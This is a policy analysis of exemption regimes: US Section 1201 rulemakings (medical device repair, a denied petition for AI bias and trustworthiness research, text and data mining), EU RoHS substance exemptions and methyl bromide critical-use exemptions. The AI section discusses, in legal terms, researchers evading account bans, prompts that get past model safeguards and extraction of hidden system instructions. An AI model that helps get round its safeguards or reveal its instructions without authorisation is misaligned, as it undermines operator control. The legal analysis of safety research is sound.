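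Eight companies and individuals, including the repair website iFixit and the service company Trimedx, had asked the Office to renew the exemption. The Office set aside one petition because it consisted of two brief sentences. Trimedx described a case in which locks kept it from the software keys it needed for a repair, which left a choice between the manufacturer's service "at inflated costs" and a device that didn't work.

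Four comments opposed renewal, including those from AdvaMed, Philips North America, and a group of trade associations for films, recorded music and video games. The entertainment companies may worry that a broad reading of fair use for repair would weaken their own digital locks.

AdvaMed's filing contained the evidence the court had found missing. According to Gayed, who quotes the proposed rule of 28 October 2026, device executives submitted sworn declarations. AdvaMed argued that diagnostic software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that runs a device in the clinic, that different locks protect them, and that manufacturers license and sell them separately.

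The Office's reason, as Gayed quotes it, was that the new evidence might "cast uncertainty" on whether the old record was still reliable. The Office has decided only that it can't renew the exemption on the 2021 record, and has not accepted that AdvaMed is right. The exemption will go through the full process together with requests to widen it, and it stays in force until October 2027 in any case.

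Supporters, whose evidence is due on 7 December, can read AdvaMed's declarations before they file, an advantage most petitioners lack. But they may find the declarations hard to test, because manufacturers know how they divide up their software and what their contracts say, while a repair company sees only the devices it works on.

The Register could recommend renewing the exemption unchanged, ending it, or splitting it. A split would let technicians bypass the locks on a scanner's operating software while keeping separately licensed diagnostic tools off limits. Such an exemption might look like a compromise but be of little use to a technician who needs those tools.

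### Capture or a proper response

The argument that this is capture begins with the timing. If manufacturers sell diagnostic software separately, they have always known it. Yet they did not document those sales in the 2021 or 2024 rounds, and one of their associations told the Office that the software had no independent market. After losing two rulemakings and two court decisions on the merits, they got the question reopened by filing a better comment. Repairers must now pay for a third round of argument, while manufacturers profit from every customer who gives up on independent repair.

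The Office's conduct fits this story less well. In October 2024 the Register recommended renewing the exemption over the opposition of the same industry, which argued mainly from the *Warhol* decision and other agencies' rules. In 2026 the opponents submitted sworn factual evidence, and the Office responded to it. This responsiveness to evidence is one of the better signs that an agency has not been captured. The Office also turned down other powerful industries in the same notice. The Register still intends to recommend renewing the exemptions for vehicle repair, despite carmakers' concerns, and for text and data mining, despite publishers' concerns.

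The Office may not have had much choice either. Since the 2024 ruling, opponents can challenge a renewal in court, and judges can overturn it if officials ignored an important part of the problem. If the Register had ignored sworn evidence on the point the judges had raised weeks before, she would have invited another lawsuit and might have lost it.

The second reading is the more convincing account of what the Office did in October. But the manufacturers still gained from keeping quiet, and no rule the Office applied penalized them for it. The Office could ask opponents who bring late evidence to explain why they didn't bring it in earlier rounds, as courts do when a losing party wants to reopen a case. Without such a rule, an AI developer could likewise say little about how its system works while researchers petition for access, and produce the details only when an exemption is about to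 be renewed.

The October 2027 decision will be better evidence about regulatory capture than the October 2026 notice. If the exemption ends even though the manufacturers' declarations contain little evidence, the charge of capture will be much stronger.

### Who controls the Copyright Office

The people who will make that decision are in dispute. President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025, and the White House dismissed the Register, Shira Perlmutter, two days later. Trump named Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian can remove a Register, because the Copyright Act gives the Librarian the power to appoint one.

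The dismissal came a day after her Office released a draft report on AI, which concluded that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI models go beyond fair use. Joe Morelle, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, said the timing was no coincidence. The White House's motives remain unproven, but the episode suggests a risk in giving a single official power over AI exemptions, because even technically sound findings can be expensive for companies with access to the President.

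In September 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit allowed Perlmutter to keep working, according to a Politico report that Currier quotes. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove her while her lawsuit continues, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*. The courts have not yet finally decided whether her dismissal was legal. Her Senate testimony in May, Perlmutter (2026), still listed the exemption rulemaking among her Office's main tasks.

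The D.C. Circuit's September opinion identifies Blanche as acting Librarian. Perlmutter is suing him and, if neither leaves before October 2027, will send him her recommendation on medical devices. The dispute hasn't visibly affected the exemptions so far. Justice Department lawyers defended the medical exemption in Blanche's name, and the tenth round has kept to its timetable.

H.R. 6028, the Copyright Office bill that the House passed by voice vote in June 2026, would settle part of the conflict by making the Register a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. The bill then went to the Senate. It hasn't changed the exemption process yet, since the Office's page on the current round, which includes a correction from November, still lists the Librarian as the official who issues exemptions.

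The bill would at least clarify who is responsible for the Office. Voters could blame the President for a bad Register, whereas few people know that the Librarian appoints one. Presidential influence doesn't always favour industry. In 2013 the White House sided with phone owners against a decision the Library had made on the advice of a Register whom no President had appointed. But it did so only after more than 114,000 people signed a petition. Hospital technicians are unlikely to attract that much attention, and device manufacturers can afford lobbyists in every round of rulemaking.

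### The charge of bias

Mullin objects to the bill partly because he thinks the Office already leans towards copyright owners. In a version of his article that Techdirt reprinted, he writes that the Office "has not been a neutral advocate" and links to *Captured*, a 2016 report by the advocacy group Public Knowledge. *Captured* cited staff who moved between the Office and the entertainment industry, and readings of copyright law that courts had rejected.

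When people move between an agency and the industry it deals with, that is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular decision was wrong. The Office can fairly answer that Registers have twice recommended the medical exemption over the industry's objections, and that the courts upheld the result. Device manufacturers have complained of the opposite bias, arguing before the D.C. Circuit that the Library had in effect exempted blatant infringement.

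This reply covers only the exemptions that people won, not the petitions that failed or the ones that nobody could afford to write. Even an unbiased office would reject many of those petitions because the law makes users prove their case. That burden helped the carriers in 2012, when supporters of unlocking had to show that customers still needed to break locks, and the carriers' own policies counted as evidence against that need. Replacing the Register would not have shifted the burden of proof.

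## The petition to exempt research on AI bias and trustworthiness

A petition about AI itself also failed to meet the burden of proof. In the summer of 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office to let researchers get past the access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases." He worried that these models could worsen racial and gender inequality. The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024.

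### How the request grew

Weiss offered no draft wording, filed no evidence in the first comment round and didn't attend the hearing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which sets out the Register's recommendations for that year's rulemaking. The FloSports petition had failed three years earlier because of similar silence. But three organisations took up Weiss's petition: HackerOne, a company that helps firms find security flaws using outside hackers; the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for such work; and OpenPolicy, a policy advocacy company.

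They asked the Office for a broader exemption than Weiss had, one covering research on any harmful output, including sexual imagery, synthetic content and copyright infringement. Two of them also wanted it to go beyond generative AI and cover programs on any device "on which an AI system operates." Weiss endorsed their comments.

The supporters asked for a separate exemption because the existing one covered security research, and a serious fault such as a chatbot discriminating by race may not count as a security flaw. In the last comment round, a group of academics joined the supporters and replaced the word "alignment" in the draft with "trustworthiness", which they considered a broader and more common term. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of research on AI safety. In August 2024, a year after the petition, the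 supporters were still sending the Office proposed wording.

No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app makers), the bodies that license the digital locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment and news associations. The disc licensers objected to the exemption only where it would cover AI inside the systems that protect films, and noted that manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players. They might not have filed if the supporters had asked for an exemption only for chatbots.

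### The hearing

On 17 April 2024, five supporters and four opponents of the petition answered questions by video. According to the transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), an Office lawyer began by asking the supporters which copyrighted works they wanted to access, which digital locks prevented this, and how bypassing those locks would count as circumvention.

Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described a researcher who studies discrimination in an AI system. The company that runs the system finds out and suspends the researcher's account, so the researcher opens a new one, which the terms of service forbid. David Taylor, who represented the DVD licensing body, replied that Section 1201 doesn't govern terms of use and that the rulemaking "really has no ability to address that."

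Morgan Reed of ACT asked whether the supporters wanted to stop companies from blocking people who might be malicious hackers. Geiger said this misread the law, because neither Section 1201 nor the proposed exemption would prevent a company from suspending accounts. This answered Reed well but helped Taylor, because it meant researchers could still lose their accounts even if the exemption were granted.

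Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral student who spoke for the academics, gave the best argument for granting the exemption anyway. He cited an open letter from 350 researchers, many of whom feared legal liability as well as suspension. The exemption could have reduced that fear if Section 1201 was one of its causes.

### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, first narrowed the proposed class to generative AI that companies run on their own servers and offer online, because the supporters had given no example of Section 1201 hindering research on other systems. Researchers can download some models, such as Meta's, and test them on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues had written that independent testing concentrates on those models because no company can close the tester's account.

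The supporters' draft covered research on a chatbot hosted on a company's servers only if the owner or operator had authorised it. That would not have helped a researcher whom the company had banned, so Perlmutter analysed unauthorised research instead. She doubted whether researchers accessed any copyrighted work, because it was unsettled whether AI models are copyrightable and users of an online service may never access the model itself. But if researchers did access one, she thought all four fair use factors would favour them.

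The petition failed on causation. Its supporters had to show that researchers could lawfully get the access they needed if Section 1201 didn't prevent it. But even with an exemption, a company that dislikes the research could suspend accounts, limit usage, or change a model mid-study. Perlmutter quoted Longpre and colleagues, who supported the exemption but had written that legal protection wouldn't prevent account suspensions.

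The supporters' examples had the same weakness. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated tests led to suspension, but the team didn't say that it would have continued without Section 1201. The image service Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who had shown that it could reproduce copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, though Midjourney banned those too. There was no evidence that Midjourney threatened him with a claim under Section 1201.

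Longpre and colleagues had also cited Weiss's petition as a sign that the law deterred research. Perlmutter answered that filing a petition isn't itself evidence of harm. She accepted that supporters don't always need to produce a threatening letter from a company, but she wanted at least one concrete example. She doubted that a company could win a lawsuit over such research.

This was a fair application of the test, but the test is hard to meet for people who claim that a law deters them. Researchers who drop an idea on a lawyer's advice rarely publish anything about it. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the Register, gave more weight to the academics' statements about fear of liability. It also noted that violating a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201.

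### What researchers learned about the law

Perlmutter's conclusion depended on the scope of Section 1201, which protects only measures that effectively control access to a work. Such a measure requires a user to supply information or apply some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password system qualifies, but most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials doesn't circumvent it, even if the person had no permission to use them. Perlmutter agreed, and applied the same reasoning to researchers who open new accounts against a company's terms.

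She found that limits on how often people use a service probably don't control access in the legal sense. She took the same view of the safeguards that steer a model away from harmful answers, because a user doesn't need to supply any particular information to get past them. A prompt that defeats a safeguard goes through the system like any other prompt.

NTIA agreed about accounts and usage limits but not about all prompting. Companies often give a model hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that a researcher who gets the model to disclose these instructions circumvents an access control, so it supported an exemption. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident about how the law treats accounts and usage limits, but less confident about prompting.

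Perlmutter described the conduct as "unlikely" to fall under Section 1201 on the evidence she had, and added that she wasn't approving it. Her finding didn't cover breaking into a password system, to which other laws could also apply. A court hearing a company's lawsuit could disagree with her about Section 1201.

The evidence was also becoming outdated. One of the studies had tested Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini two months before the hearing. If a company changed how its safeguards worked, the comparison with the services Perlmutter had considered could become weaker.

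### A useful answer or a wasted year

The Librarian adopted the whole recommendation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). On a favourable reading, the process gave researchers something better than what they had asked for. An exemption would have ended after three years unless renewed and would have protected only people who met its definition of good-faith research, whereas Perlmutter's interpretation of Section 1201 does not expire and applies to anyone who does the same thing. She also warned that an exemption could have implied that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

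However, the clarification may not have reached everyone who needed it. The Register's reasoning takes up more than thirty pages of a long recommendation, and the headline of IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) mentions only the refusal. A university lawyer who read only the headline could easily have concluded that the research was illegal.

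The refusal can also be read less favourably. After it was issued in October 2024, companies could still suspend researchers' accounts for the same work as before. Perlmutter called the research valuable and wrote that other agencies might have the authority to help and that Congress might wish to act, but none of them had to respond. During the comment rounds, the entertainment associations had argued that an exemption was premature because the government was already working on AI policy. One of their examples was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

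Perlmutter also invited the supporters to return in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their research. That route had just worked for Public Knowledge and iFixit, which lost a request covering commercial and industrial equipment in 2021 because they had too little evidence. They returned with four detailed examples and in 2024 won an exemption for repairing food preparation machines in shops and restaurants. But more evidence helps only if the ban is the obstacle. AI researchers who accepted the invitation also had to wait until June 2026 to petition for an exemption that would start in October 2027, four years after Weiss's request.

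The refusal was probably correct, and the legal answer was worth having, but it took fourteen months to find out whether Section 1201 applied at all. The Office couldn't easily have settled this when it published the proposed classes in October 2023, because Weiss's petition gave little detail about what was stopping researchers, and the academics with first-hand experience didn't file until the last comment round. But it could have asked supporters in writing that autumn the question it later raised at the hearing. An AI exemption process would benefit from an early ruling on whether the obligation covers the conduct, before both sides prepare three rounds of evidence.

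A faster process would still have left researchers dependent on the companies, because an exemption can remove only the harm caused by its own statute. Phone unlocking worked because customers already had the phones, and repair technicians have physical access to the scanners, so both can do the work once the ban no longer applies to them. A chatbot runs on its owner's servers, and the owner can shut a researcher out without relying on copyright law. Perlmutter wrote that earlier exemptions were for works and devices that people had lawfully obtained, and that she would have "significant reservations" about one for other people's servers. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of running the models.

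The same limit would apply to an exemption process in an AI law. If a legislature prohibited tampering with the safeguards of AI systems and let an authority exempt researchers, companies could still ban those researchers under their terms of service. To prevent that, the legislature would have to require companies to give researchers access, which an exemption cannot do.

### Text and data mining

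In the same round, the Office widened the two exemptions for text and data mining by academics. For this research, the digital lock was the actual obstacle. A university can own thousands of e-books and discs but be unable to analyse them without breaking their encryption, and no company can disable the university's copies.

Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to reach a wide public, had asked in 2023 to renew both exemptions. According to its *Copyright Office Recommends Renewal of the Existing Text Data Mining Exemptions* (2023), nobody opposed renewal for books, and the Office noted that researchers were actively relying on the exemption. The petitioners had an example of such research, the kind of evidence the AI researchers lacked.

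The 2024 change lets a university open its collection to researchers at other nonprofit universities for their own projects. It also eased the petitioners' problem of checking results, by changing the rules on when researchers may view the works themselves. Many conditions remain, including these from the text that the U.S. Copyright Office recommended for books:

- The university must own a lawfully acquired copy of each work or hold a licence with no time limit.
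- Researchers may view the works only for text and data mining research or teaching.
- Outside researchers must log in over a secure connection.
- If copyright owners reasonably believe that their work is in the collection, the university must tell them on request how it protects the files.

The US exemptions for text and data mining cover only scholarly research and teaching at nonprofit universities. Text and data mining laws in the EU, Singapore and Japan are broader and also permit much general machine learning, including the training of generative models (Authors Alliance, *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

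The exemption has still helped scholars develop new research methods, according to the Association of Research Libraries' newsletter (ARL, 2026). When publishers raised concerns about renewing it in the current round, the Office replied that nonprofit researchers may already use it to compile AI training data, according to Gayed.

That answer came a month after comments on renewals closed, and nobody had to win a new exemption to get it. In 2024 NTIA had suggested a similar shortcut for the AI researchers, reading the existing security exemption to cover some research on bias. Perlmutter declined, partly because no participant had asked to expand that exemption and partly because the exemption required lawful acquisition or authorisation, which the researchers didn't have. Interpretation is much faster than a petition, but it can help only people whose work fits an existing exemption.

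## EU exemptions for hazardous substances in electronics

If a company applies on time to renew an EU exemption for a hazardous substance in electronics, the old exemption stays in force until the European Commission decides, however long that takes. Copyright exemptions, by contrast, end on schedule unless somebody renews them. The EU rule kept mercury-filled fluorescent tubes legal to sell for seven years after their exemption was due to end.

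### The ban and the test for an exemption

The European Union's *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011), usually called RoHS for "restriction of hazardous substances", replaced a first version from 2003. It bans ten substances from electrical and electronic equipment sold in the EU, including lead, mercury, cadmium and several flame retardants and plastic softeners. Traces are legal up to 0.1% by weight, or 0.01% for cadmium. The limit applies to each uniform material in a product, such as solder, so a manufacturer can't comply by putting a leaded part into a heavy machine.

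Two annexes list the exemptions, one for all equipment and one for medical devices and monitoring instruments. Each entry describes a use and often sets a limit, such as 3 milligrams of mercury in a T5 fluorescent tube. These are class exemptions, so one company's application also helps its competitors.

The Commission can grant or renew an exemption if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Replacing the substance is scientifically or technically impracticable.
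- The substitutes are not reliable enough.
- Replacing the substance would probably do more harm than good to the environment, health and consumer safety.

The exemption also must not weaken protection under REACH, the EU's general chemicals law. The Commission must consider the availability of substitutes and the economic and social effects of switching, but higher cost alone does not justify an exemption. Exemptions can last up to five years for most equipment and up to seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments, and the Commission can renew them any number of times.

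### What happens at the end date

A company that wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before the exemption expires. The original text, which the UK still publishes as *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), also required the Commission to decide at least six months before the expiry date unless special circumstances justified a different deadline. EU legislators deleted that requirement in 2017. Since then the Commission has only had to send the applicant a timetable within a month of receiving the application.

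If the Commission refuses a renewal, the exemption ends between 12 and 18 months after the decision. An exemption ends on its original date only if nobody applied in time to renew it. The component maker TDK Electronics tells customers that exemptions end only if nobody applies to extend them or the Commission rejects every application.

A company asking for a new exemption must comply with the ban until the Commission grants the request, according to the Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* page. Approval can take years even if the technical case is sound. In March 2017 consultants recommended an exemption for products containing recovered PVC plastic, according to the UK Government (2024), but the Commission suspended the request until it had amended REACH in May 2023.

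### Seven more years for fluorescent tubes

Mercury in a fluorescent tube produces ultraviolet light, which a coating on the glass turns into visible light. The exemption for these tubes was due to end on 21 July 2016. The European Commission received renewal applications on 19 December 2014 and 15 January 2015 (*Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/284*, 2022). The second arrived six days before the application deadline.

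Under the rules at the time, the Commission should normally have decided on the renewal requests by January 2016. But the directive had given most of the older exemptions the same latest expiry date, so the requests came in together. In August 2015 the Commission opened a single consultation on 83 of them.

It rejected the applications for the tubes on 16 December 2021, almost seven years after the first one arrived. It had concluded that reliable mercury-free substitutes were now available and that the benefits of switching clearly outweighed any harm. The two most familiar types, T5 and T8, got the longest transition and stayed legal until 24 August 2023. (That is twenty months after the decision, so the Commission seems to have counted the 18 months from publication in February 2022.)

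If the Commission had granted a full five-year renewal on time, the exemption would have expired in July 2021 unless manufacturers had applied again. Because the Commission instead refused the renewal late, manufacturers kept the exemption for two years longer.

Substitutes for the tubes may not have been good enough in 2016, and the Commission didn't say when they became so. It is therefore hard to know how much avoidable mercury the delay kept on sale.

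Compact fluorescent lamps had the same application dates, and the Commission rejected their renewal on 13 December 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/276* (2022) notes that energy-efficiency rules had already kept many of these lamps off the market since September 2021, so the Commission chose the shortest transition.

The Commission did renew some exemptions, granting five years for compact lamps that give off ultraviolet light and three years for other special-purpose compact lamps, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

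### Lead in steel, aluminium and copper

Manufacturers add small amounts of lead to metals mainly to make them easier to cut and shape. For most equipment, the exemptions for leaded steel, aluminium and copper were due to end in mid-2021. Between 2 December 2019 and 20 January 2020, businesses applied to renew them, and the Commission made its decision on 8 September 2025. The new rules have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Conformance's *RoHS lead exemption changes* (2026).

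Most of that time went on two consultants' studies and the gaps between them. The first ran from October 2020 to February 2022. The second started in August 2023, after companies had applied to renew the steel and aluminium exemptions for other kinds of equipment, and ended in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive* of 8 September 2025 summarises what the consultants found for each metal:

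- **Aluminium for machining:** Reliable lead-free substitutes existed for most equipment, and the switch had already been evident in the 2016 review. Gas valves in household appliances were the last use without a substitute.
- **Steel for machining:** Lead was replaceable in some cases, but the consultants couldn't establish which ones. Industry had made hardly any progress since 2015.
- **Copper:** There were many signs that lead was replaceable in some uses, but the consultants couldn't draw a clear line around them.

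The Commission ended the aluminium exemption for most equipment, with the maximum transition of 18 months. It renewed the exemptions for steel and copper.

| Exemption | First application | Original end date (most equipment) | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in compact fluorescent lamps | December 2014 | July 2016 | December 2021 | Ended February 2023 |
| Mercury in T5 and T8 tubes | December 2014 | July 2016 | December 2021 | Ended August 2023 |
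| Lead in aluminium for machining | December 2019 | May 2021 | September 2025 | Ends in 2027 for most equipment |
| Lead in steel for machining | January 2020 | July 2021 | September 2025 | Renewed to June 2027 |

In the copper decision, missing evidence favored the applicants, even though they formally carry the burden of proof. Experts from the member states complained that the applicants had supplied too little information and argued that there should be no exemption without proof. The Commission still renewed the whole copper exemption because it couldn't tell which uses still needed it, whereas a copyright petitioner with so little evidence would have lost.

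The Commission responded to the complaint by granting short renewals and warned that it would have to consider refusing next time if the data were still incomplete. The warning may have little effect, at least for steel. The renewed steel exemption ends on 30 June 2027, so applications for the next renewal were due by the end of December 2025. That was less than six weeks after the decision was published on 21 November, which is too little time for a serious trial of a new alloy. According to the compliance vendor Regilient, companies filed new renewal requests on 16 December 2025. If so, the steel exemption will stay in force past its new end date as well, unless the Commission decides on the requests before then.

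### What the Commission found about its own process

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2011/65/EU* (2023), which draws heavily on a study by outside consultants, concluded that the exemption process was not transparent or efficient enough. Several people consulted for it said that decisions took 12 to 18 months in 2006 and three years or more by 2020. The Commission put the average at over 24 months in December 2022, when more than 60 requests, mostly for renewals, were waiting for a decision.

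Part of the delay arises because each change to the list needs its own delegated act, a measure the Commission uses to amend parts of a law under powers granted by that law. Parliament and the member states' governments then have two months to object, and most countries have to amend their national law to match. The Commission had adopted about 80 such acts by the end of 2022.

The list of exemptions has become longer and more detailed. It filled one page in 2003, six in 2011 and 18 in 2022, including some expired entries. The Commission has narrowed broad exemptions to the uses that still need them, as the directive intended, but each new entry can need its own renewal. Different end dates for different types of equipment add more renewals, and the exemption for lead in copper had three end dates.

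Small requests go through the same procedure as large ones. One exemption in the medical annex involved less than a gram of lead, and a single manufacturer requested another for one specific system. The exemption for high-temperature solder covers between 150 and 9,400 tonnes of lead a year, a range so wide that it suggests the authorities know little about the uses they are exempting. The wording of the solder exemption had not changed since 2003, and the Commission took from January 2020 to September 2025 to decide on its latest renewal.

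The Commission spends very little on running the exemption process. Between 2017 and 2022 it spent an average of about €150,000 a year on studies and the equivalent of one full-time employee. National governments may have spent more, since the Commission estimated that copying the changes into their own laws cost them €165,000 to €991,000 a year. More staff would probably have shortened the queue at a trivial cost compared with the size of the industry.

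Only businesses in the supply chain can apply for an exemption to be granted, renewed or revoked. They often apply as a consortium and pay no fee, though the UK, which has its own version of the rules, introduced one in 2023. Environmental groups can comment in consultations, but they contributed little even to the evaluation, mainly because they had no staff working on the directive.

That leaves the makers of substitutes as the best check on an applicant's claims. The Commission considers their evidence essential where a technology is specialised, but has noticed fewer outside parties contributing to recent assessments. The consultation on the lead alloys in 2020 and 2021 drew seven to twelve specific contributions for each exemption.

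Most importantly, the Commission could not confirm in its evaluation that making companies regularly justify their exemptions encourages them to replace hazardous substances. Some applications repeated the arguments of earlier ones and their estimates of how long a switch would take, even many years later. The quantity of lead in one long-standing use had not fallen in twenty years.

There is some evidence that the exemption process helped reduce the use of hazardous substances. The amount of mercury in fluorescent lamps fell partly because the Commission tightened the exemptions, and investment in LED lighting followed the time limits on mercury lamps. The Commission estimates that the ban helped cut lead, mercury and cadmium in new equipment by about two thirds between 2003 and 2016. But the model behind that figure assumed full compliance and left out the exemptions, so it can't show whether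 the exemption process helped.

### Who gains from a slow decision

A company that still uses a banned substance should almost always apply to renew its exemption, even if it expects a refusal. Suppose it applies 18 months before the exemption ends and the Commission refuses. Under the original deadline, the refusal would have come six months before the end date, and the transition period of 12 to 18 months would have extended the exemption by six to 12 months. Decisions now take 24 months on average, so the exemption lasts 18 to 24 months longer than planned, and each further month of delay adds another month of legal sales.

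Nothing in the evaluation shows that applicants stall on purpose, and many complained about the wait. But the default rewards delay, because the exemption continues while vague data leads to more questions and studies. A company that finds a good substitute early has little reason to tell the Commission, unless it sells the substitute.

The default also reduces the pressure on the Commission to decide, because no product becomes illegal when officials are late. Delays harm recycling workers, the environment and the firms that invested in substitutes. Those firms lose sales to competitors that didn't.

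The process is slow even when everyone behaves well. With five-year exemptions, a good new substitute waits two and a half years on average for the next renewal application. The decision then takes about two years and the transition at least one. A business could apply to revoke the exemption sooner, but its application would join the same queue.

A similar rule for AI would mostly help companies that already had an exemption. A developer could keep operating under an exemption based on evidence about a system it had replaced years before, while a newcomer with a better case had to meet the full obligation while it waited.

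### Industry's case for more time

Manufacturers have good reasons to want an exemption to continue while the Commission decides whether to renew it. If it lapsed in the meantime, a late decision could make a hospital scanner illegal to sell even though its maker had filed on time and no substitute existed. It would be unfair to punish the maker for a delay it can't prevent.

Switching also takes longer than finding an alternative material. Some of the Commission's technical assessments found that even an 18-month transition would have considerable negative economic and social effects, because companies need longer to adapt complex supply chains. Medical devices go through long checks before sale, and their makers want exemptions to last longer than seven years. Some also told the Commission that searching for substitutes used research money they would have spent on better products.

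The consultants found that even a small cut in the lead limit for aluminium, from 0.4% to 0.3%, would require makers of industrial instruments to redesign equipment and sometimes qualify it again. Replacing lead can also do harm, because the lead in cast aluminium comes from recycled scrap and diluting it with new metal would use more energy.

These arguments justify only a time-limited extension. A manufacturer that needs three years to test a part can request that period and submit its test plan, and the Commission can grant it. The evaluation found, however, that applicants often asked for the maximum period without substantiating the request. The present system also hurts industry, because manufacturers cannot plan a product around an end date that might move by six months or six years.

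### The move to the European Chemicals Agency

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2456* (2025) gives the technical assessment to the European Chemicals Agency, which already does similar work under REACH. The change will apply from 13 August 2027. The European Parliament approved it in October 2025 by 477 votes to 93, with 76 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote.

Companies will then apply to the agency, which must reject an application if the company doesn't supply missing information in time. Other interested parties get three months to submit evidence. The agency's committee on socioeconomic analysis will assess every application, and its committee on risk will also assess applications for new exemptions. The committees' final opinions are due within 12 months of a complete application, and the Commission must decide within nine months of receiving them.

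A standing agency and a completeness check should improve the evidence. The procedure still favours applicants, who will see the committees' draft opinions and have four weeks to comment on them, a right the directive does not give to makers of substitutes.

The new deadlines would have helped with the lamps, but they don't fit the 18-month rule for renewals. The deadlines total 21 months (12 plus nine), so a company that applies at the last moment could receive its decision three months after its exemption was due to end. With the transition period, a refused exemption would last 15 to 21 months past its end date, even if everyone met every deadline. If the Commission misses its deadline, the exemption continues, as it does now.

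The directive also changes how the EU adds substances to the ban. The last review began in 2015 and covered seven substances or groups of substances. The consultants' report came out in February 2021, but by the end of 2023 the Commission had not restricted any of the seven. From 2027 the Commission must consider a review at least every four years, but it still doesn't have to add any substances.

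## Yearly exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide

Exemptions from the worldwide ban on methyl bromide lasted one year and covered a fixed number of tonnes. A country had to apply again to get another exemption, so it gained nothing from delay, unlike companies that apply for EU electronics exemptions. Developed countries had permission for about 16,050 tonnes in 2005 and less than 3 tonnes in 2025, and no country applied in 2026.

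Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers put into soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. It also damages the ozone layer. In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase it out. Developed countries had until 2005 and developing countries until 2015. After those dates, farmers could use newly made gas only for purposes that the member countries accepted as critical.

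### What a country had to show

Governments applied on behalf of their farmers. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the parties, reprints the criteria from 1997 in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). A government had to show that:

- losing methyl bromide for this use would significantly disrupt a market
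- users had no technically and economically feasible alternative that suited their crops and was acceptable for health and the environment
- users were taking all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions
- existing stocks could not meet the need
- somebody was making a proper effort to test alternatives and get them approved, with research programmes in place in developed countries.

The last criterion made the search for a substitute a condition of the exemption. The first criterion is weaker than the test the parties had used for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. Gareau (2008) points out in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* that a CFC use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, harm to one group of growers could be enough. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated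 with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* cites a related criticism, that the reviewers considered market disruption without weighing the health and environmental costs of continued use.

For the 2025 exemption, Canada applied in January 2024. TEAP's methyl bromide committee met in Vietnam in March and published an interim recommendation in May and a final one in August. The parties decided at their annual meeting. The evidence was therefore about a year old when the exemption began and two years old when it ended, compared with almost four years in the US copyright process.

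The committee had 18 members in 2024 and works by consensus. Its members declare their interests; co-chair Marta Pizano, for example, states in UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* that she is a consultant who often works for the agencies that implement the protocol.

The committee checked each government's request against standard assumptions about how much methyl bromide a hectare needs when growers mix it with another fumigant, chloropicrin, and cover the soil with plastic film that holds the gas in. If a country assumed a higher dose without a good reason, such as a national law, the committee cut the request. It also recommended less when a country couldn't show that all of its growers lacked an alternative. The parties had to approve any change to these assumptions a year in advance, so countries knew the standard before they applied.

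The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also publicly listed each critical use, with its permitted locations and conditions, and updated the list every year. According to EPA's *List of Critical Uses*, ginger, tobacco, golf courses, cocoa beans and pistachios had all dropped off the list.

### How the amounts fell

The table gives the tonnes that the parties approved for each year. The figures up to 2024 come from TEAP, and the last row comes from UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*. (For 2010 the table gives the sum of the national figures, which is about 4 tonnes below TEAP's printed total.)

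| Year | United States | All developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 16,050 | not yet banned |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 13,418 | not yet banned |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 9,161 | not yet banned |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 6,990 | not yet banned |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 5,255 | not yet banned |
| 2010 | 3,235 | 3,863 | not yet banned |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 2,343 | not yet banned |
| 2012 | 994 | 1,261 | not yet banned |
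| 2013 | 562 | 611 | not yet banned |
| 2014 | 442 | 484 | not yet banned |
| 2015 | 377 | 412 | 333 |
| 2016 | 235 | 270 | 388 |
| 2017 | 0 | 35 | 255 |
| 2018 | 0 | 35 | 210 |
| 2019 | 0 | 34 | 82 |
| 2020 | 0 | 34 | 55 |
| 2021 | 0 | 34 | 36 |
| 2022 | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| 2023 | 0 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

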